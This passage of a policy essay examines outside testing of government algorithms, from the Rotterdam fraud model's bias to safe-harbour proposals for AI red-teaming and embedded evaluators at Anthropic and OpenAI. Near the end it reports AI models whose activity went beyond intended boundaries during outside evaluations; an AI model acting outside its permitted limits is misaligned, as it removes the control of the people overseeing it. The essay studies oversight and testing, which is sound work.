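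The model took 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions, and combined the results into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city investigated the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. In some investigations, officials visited people's homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

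It took the reporters nearly two years to get what they needed. They sent information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam disclosed the most. The city handed over the code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but sent charts that summarised it.

The file containing the charts also contained the data, one row per person, without names or postcodes. The reporters found it by reading the file's code, much as Josh Renaud had found the teachers' Social Security numbers in Missouri. They moved the data to a secure place, consulted privacy experts and media lawyers, and decided to keep it until publication under the European exemptions for journalism. The city reacted much more calmly than Missouri's governor had. It asked the reporters to delete the data and reported its own mistake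 to its privacy officer.

To find out whether a trait by itself raised the score, the reporters made two copies of the data. They made everyone in one copy a man and everyone in the other a woman, left everything else alone, and ran both through the model. A model passes this test, called controlled statistical parity, if

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Rotterdam's model flagged people as high-risk 1.25 times as often when the data recorded them as women, and about 2.2 times as often when it recorded them as having poor Dutch.

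The copies matter because some traits often occur together. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the real data. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits associated with being a parent.

The model was also not very accurate. The city's evaluation found it 50% better than random selection, and random checks found a rule breach, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% improvement applies to that 21% rate, roughly two-thirds of the people the model selected had broken no rule.

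The test showed that some traits raised people's risk scores. But the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters couldn't tell how many people the model had wrongly flagged, or whether it wrongly flagged women more often than men. Different scores alone wouldn't prove that it did, because a model built to find breaches will score two groups differently if one really does break the rules more often. The training data was also unrepresentative, with 52 people under 27 when a representative set would have had about 880.

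The Rotterdam case is weaker evidence for outside testing than its fame suggests, because the journalists were not the first to find the bias. The city said it had found the bias in its own tests and had changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the suspension followed criticism from external auditors with government backing. Official oversight worked, but only after the model had been in use for four years. The city's code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used it. The journalists added a detailed public account, which helped people whom officials had investigated begin to understand why.

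The reporters spent those two years asking for documents, so fear of prosecution does not explain the delay either. Once they had the model, they could run it on their own computers without inventing applications or affecting anyone's payments. If the city had refused, the nearest substitute would have been to submit false claims to a public office, which can be a crime. A right to inspect can therefore remove some of the legal risk as well as the secrecy.

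### Who may look inside

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess how a "high-risk" system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify whom the system could harm and how staff will oversee it. The public body sends the results to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and puts a summary in an EU database. The public can read most of that database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a closed section. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documentation and, if that is not enough, ask for technical tests, but newspapers and universities get no general right to run the model.

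These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists education, law enforcement and border management among these uses. The annex also covers decisions on eligibility for public benefits, though a city might argue that choosing whom to investigate is not such a decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, so the models that have been running longest may be the last it covers.

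In the United States, the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses. An outsider can learn from the inventory that a system exists, but the memorandum creates no right to test it or to see the full assessment. It also does not bind states, which run unemployment systems like Michigan's.

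Freedom-of-information laws fill part of the gap. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American nonprofit, used them to get contracts for a fraud-scoring product made by the company Pondera. The contracts provided for validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, some agencies resisted or called them proprietary and others never replied, Feathers reports. Under the contracts, agencies had received evidence about whether the product worked, but the people it scored could not see that evidence.

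India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing law and voluntary measures, and give outsiders no right to inspect a government model. The Right to Information Act of 2005 is more useful because it lets citizens inspect and copy records that a public authority holds or controls. Those records should include a contractor's test report if the authority is entitled to it. In 2022 the Internet Freedom Foundation learned through a request under the Act that Delhi Police treated a facial-recognition similarity score above 80% as a positive match.

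The Act lets officials withhold trade secrets unless a larger public interest requires disclosure. In November 2025 the government brought into force an amendment that removed the public-interest test from the exemption for personal information, though a general public-interest override remains. Since 2023 CERT-In has been among the security bodies that the Act largely exempts, so a researcher can hardly use it to find out what CERT-In did with a report.

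An agency can avoid many of these disputes when it buys a system. Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithms require suppliers to explain how a system works and to cooperate with audits. But an audit clause usually gives the right to audit to the agency, which may not want to use it. To help outsiders, the contract would have to make test results public and let an evaluator whom the supplier did not choose run the model. Some suppliers will charge more or refuse to bid on those terms. If an agency accepts secrecy to save money, the people it may wrongly accuse bear the consequences, though they had no say in the contract.

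### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders see far more than these laws require, though on their own terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that several staff of METR, an AI-testing nonprofit, now had "employee-like access" inside the company. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine, and METR publishes its own results.

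In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers must therefore take part of the report on trust, but they know which conclusions this affects.

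OpenAI had been more restrictive. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators could publish freely about released models but needed approval or were bound by confidentiality agreements for pre-release results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

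Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

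Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

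The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

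Public agencies should copy the rule that lets evaluators disclose limits on their access. If a tax office refused to show an evaluator its error rates, the evaluator could then tell the public about the refusal. Companies are free to choose their evaluators, but agencies should not be, because they could pass over everyone who had criticised them.

### Safe-harbour proposals for AI research

There are few embedded evaluators, and most researchers will go on testing from outside. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a legal safe harbour in which a company would authorise good-faith research and promise not to sue, as agencies do in CISA's template. The company would also waive the terms of use that forbid such research. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and stop if they reached other people's data.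 The paper's most important condition is that the company must not be able to decide alone who acted in good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta had reserved for themselves.

The paper also proposes a technical safe harbour, because researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, offer appeals, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. They could also reduce favouritism by letting universities or nonprofits decide who gets access, though the authors concede that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out critics.

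Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared way to pass reports to everyone affected. The last proposal matters for governments because a fault in one company's model may appear in many agencies' chatbots, and the person who finds it in one has no way to identify the others.

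In January 2026, HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework based on similar ideas that organisations can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's policy and extends to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research excludes extortion and refers disagreements about good faith to common best practices in the field (HackerOne's own guidance). That may be enough when a company and a researcher both want the flaw fixed, but it would do little to resolve a dispute with a minister who wants the researcher arrested.

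### When the operator is a state

All of these are voluntary promises by companies, and several would work differently if a public agency made them.

| Term | When a company offers it | When a public agency offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to test | Makes access to the company's own systems lawful | The same, but contractors must agree for theirs |
| Promise not to sue | Removes the likeliest civil claim | Does not bind police, prosecutors or other agencies |
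| Waiver of terms of use | Allows false profiles on the company's site | Cannot suspend laws against false statements to officials |
| Protection of accounts | Saves the researcher's tools | May also save the researcher's access to benefits or tax records |
| Redaction of secrets | Keeps information from competitors | Commercial reasons carry less weight, security reasons more |
| Full report to an oversight board | Informs people who can overrule managers | Could go to a national auditor or a parliamentary committee |

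*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that a company's safe harbour covers only civil claims. It recommends that governments address criminal liability separately, by statute if researchers are to have a guarantee. A legislature can cover both civil and criminal liability in one law, and it can bind agencies that would not have volunteered. The difficulty is that the law would limit the government's power to punish its critics, and the officials who draft it work for that government.

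### Eight clauses

Each of the following clauses, meant for a statute, answers a failure in an existing law or a past case.

1. *The law covers unlawful bias, wrong advice and serious error as well as security flaws.* Most present protections leave these other faults out. The clause should list the kinds of harm, because a general word like "accountability" would cover too much.

2. *Contractors and model developers are bound.* In Budapest, the company that built the ticket shop filed the criminal complaint. Agencies should have to buy systems only on terms under which every supplier permits the tests that the law protects and gives up claims over them. For contracts already signed, the agency should publish which parts of a system outsiders may not touch.

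3. *Protection extends to criminal charges and civil claims, at every level of government.* Otherwise it would miss threats like those against Renaud, under state law, and David Leroy Ross, in a civil court. For tests that use matched applications, the clause must also name the offence of making false statements to officials. It could require the tester to register the invented identities beforehand with an independent body and to withdraw each application before the agency pays anything.

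4. *Testers may keep only the data they need as proof.* They should stop at the first stranger's file, or the law would protect someone who copied a whole database to make a point. A rule that testers must delete everything at once would be too strict, though, because it would have prevented the Rotterdam test. An independent body should be able to approve the temporary use of data without names, under secure conditions.

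5. *Testers report quickly and may publish after a fixed time.* Belgium requires notice within 24 hours and official agreement before publication, so a late email or a silent official can defeat an honest researcher. A few working days for the report and 90 days before publication would be more reasonable, with one extension if an independent body finds a specific danger. A late report should cost the tester protection only if the delay caused harm. Findings of bias rarely need 90 days of secrecy, since a thief can't do much with the news that a model marks down women.

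6. *Someone other than the agency receives a copy of the report.* New York kept its faulty chatbot online long after reporters had exposed it, and Nisarga Adhikary heard little while he waited for the exam board to act. A national auditor or an ombudsman who answers to parliament could ask the agency for a public reply by a set date. A cybersecurity centre under the government's control is less suitable for reports that embarrass ministers.

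7. *A judge considers the protection early.* Years can pass between a search and a trial, as in Tim Burke's case. Police who ask for a warrant should have to tell the judge about any report the suspect sent to the agency. They should copy seized devices and return them within a fixed period. If the tester produces notes and a timely report, the prosecution should have to show promptly which condition the tester broke, or the court should end the case.

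8. *Agencies may not retaliate.* Adhikary was still waiting for his exam results from the board whose marking system he had entered. An agency can punish a tester without going near a court, by suspending an account, delaying a benefit or leaving a university out of a grant. The clause should let the tester challenge such a decision and require the agency to show that it had another reason.

The clause giving testers a right to publish will probably meet the most resistance, because ministers would no longer control when bad news comes out. Without that clause, the rest of the law could help governments keep faults secret, since testers would have to report them to officials and could not tell anyone else.

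### Live services, secret systems and AI agents

People depend on government services more than on most chatbots, which is a good reason to limit how many tests researchers run and when. A test that slows down a benefits portal on payment day could leave families without money, and a hundred invented applications take staff time away from real claimants. Agencies could also offer a copy of the system for testing, as long as an independent body confirms that the copy matches the live version. Otherwise an agency could dismiss every finding as a fault in the copy, much as India's school board dismissed Adhikary's findings by saying the site was a test environment.

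Few governments would let strangers probe a secret system such as an intelligence database, and the law should not protect people who do. Vetted evaluators could examine such systems instead and give their full report to a parliamentary committee, as Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a board committee at OpenAI. The agency should not be the only judge of what is secret, and testers should keep their legal protection unless they could have learned before starting that a system was classed as secret.

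Tax and welfare offices make a more modest argument for secrecy, that cheats will adapt once they know what a fraud model checks. This is true for some variables. If a model flags cash deposits above a certain amount, people who know the amount can stay below it. But the argument makes little sense for age or gender, which people can't change to avoid an investigation and which often matter most in a discrimination claim. An agency could therefore publish tests for protected traits while keeping its thresholds secret.

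AI agents make the objection about scale much more serious than it was when legislators wrote the European exemptions. One student with a capable agent could probe every municipal website in a country in a few days. Even if each test were harmless, the resulting reports could overwhelm the offices that have to read them. Agents can also act outside the limits of a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity had extended beyond the intended boundaries during evaluations by two outside partners. Those partners were invited professionals, and an amateur working alone is likely to have weaker controls.

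The law could protect small manual tests without any prior step and require notice for automated tests above a set volume. The notice should go to the independent body rather than the agency being tested, which could handle that week's applications with unusual care if it knew a bias test was coming. A person should remain responsible for each agent used in testing, restrict in advance which addresses it can reach, keep complete logs and stop it at once if it leaves those limits. A tester who took these precautions and promptly reported an agent that left its limits should keep the protection, unless they restarted the same agent without fixing the cause.

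These rules would slightly slow honest testers but not criminals. A complete ban on automated testing would not slow criminals either, and it would deprive agencies of warnings from the people most willing to give them.
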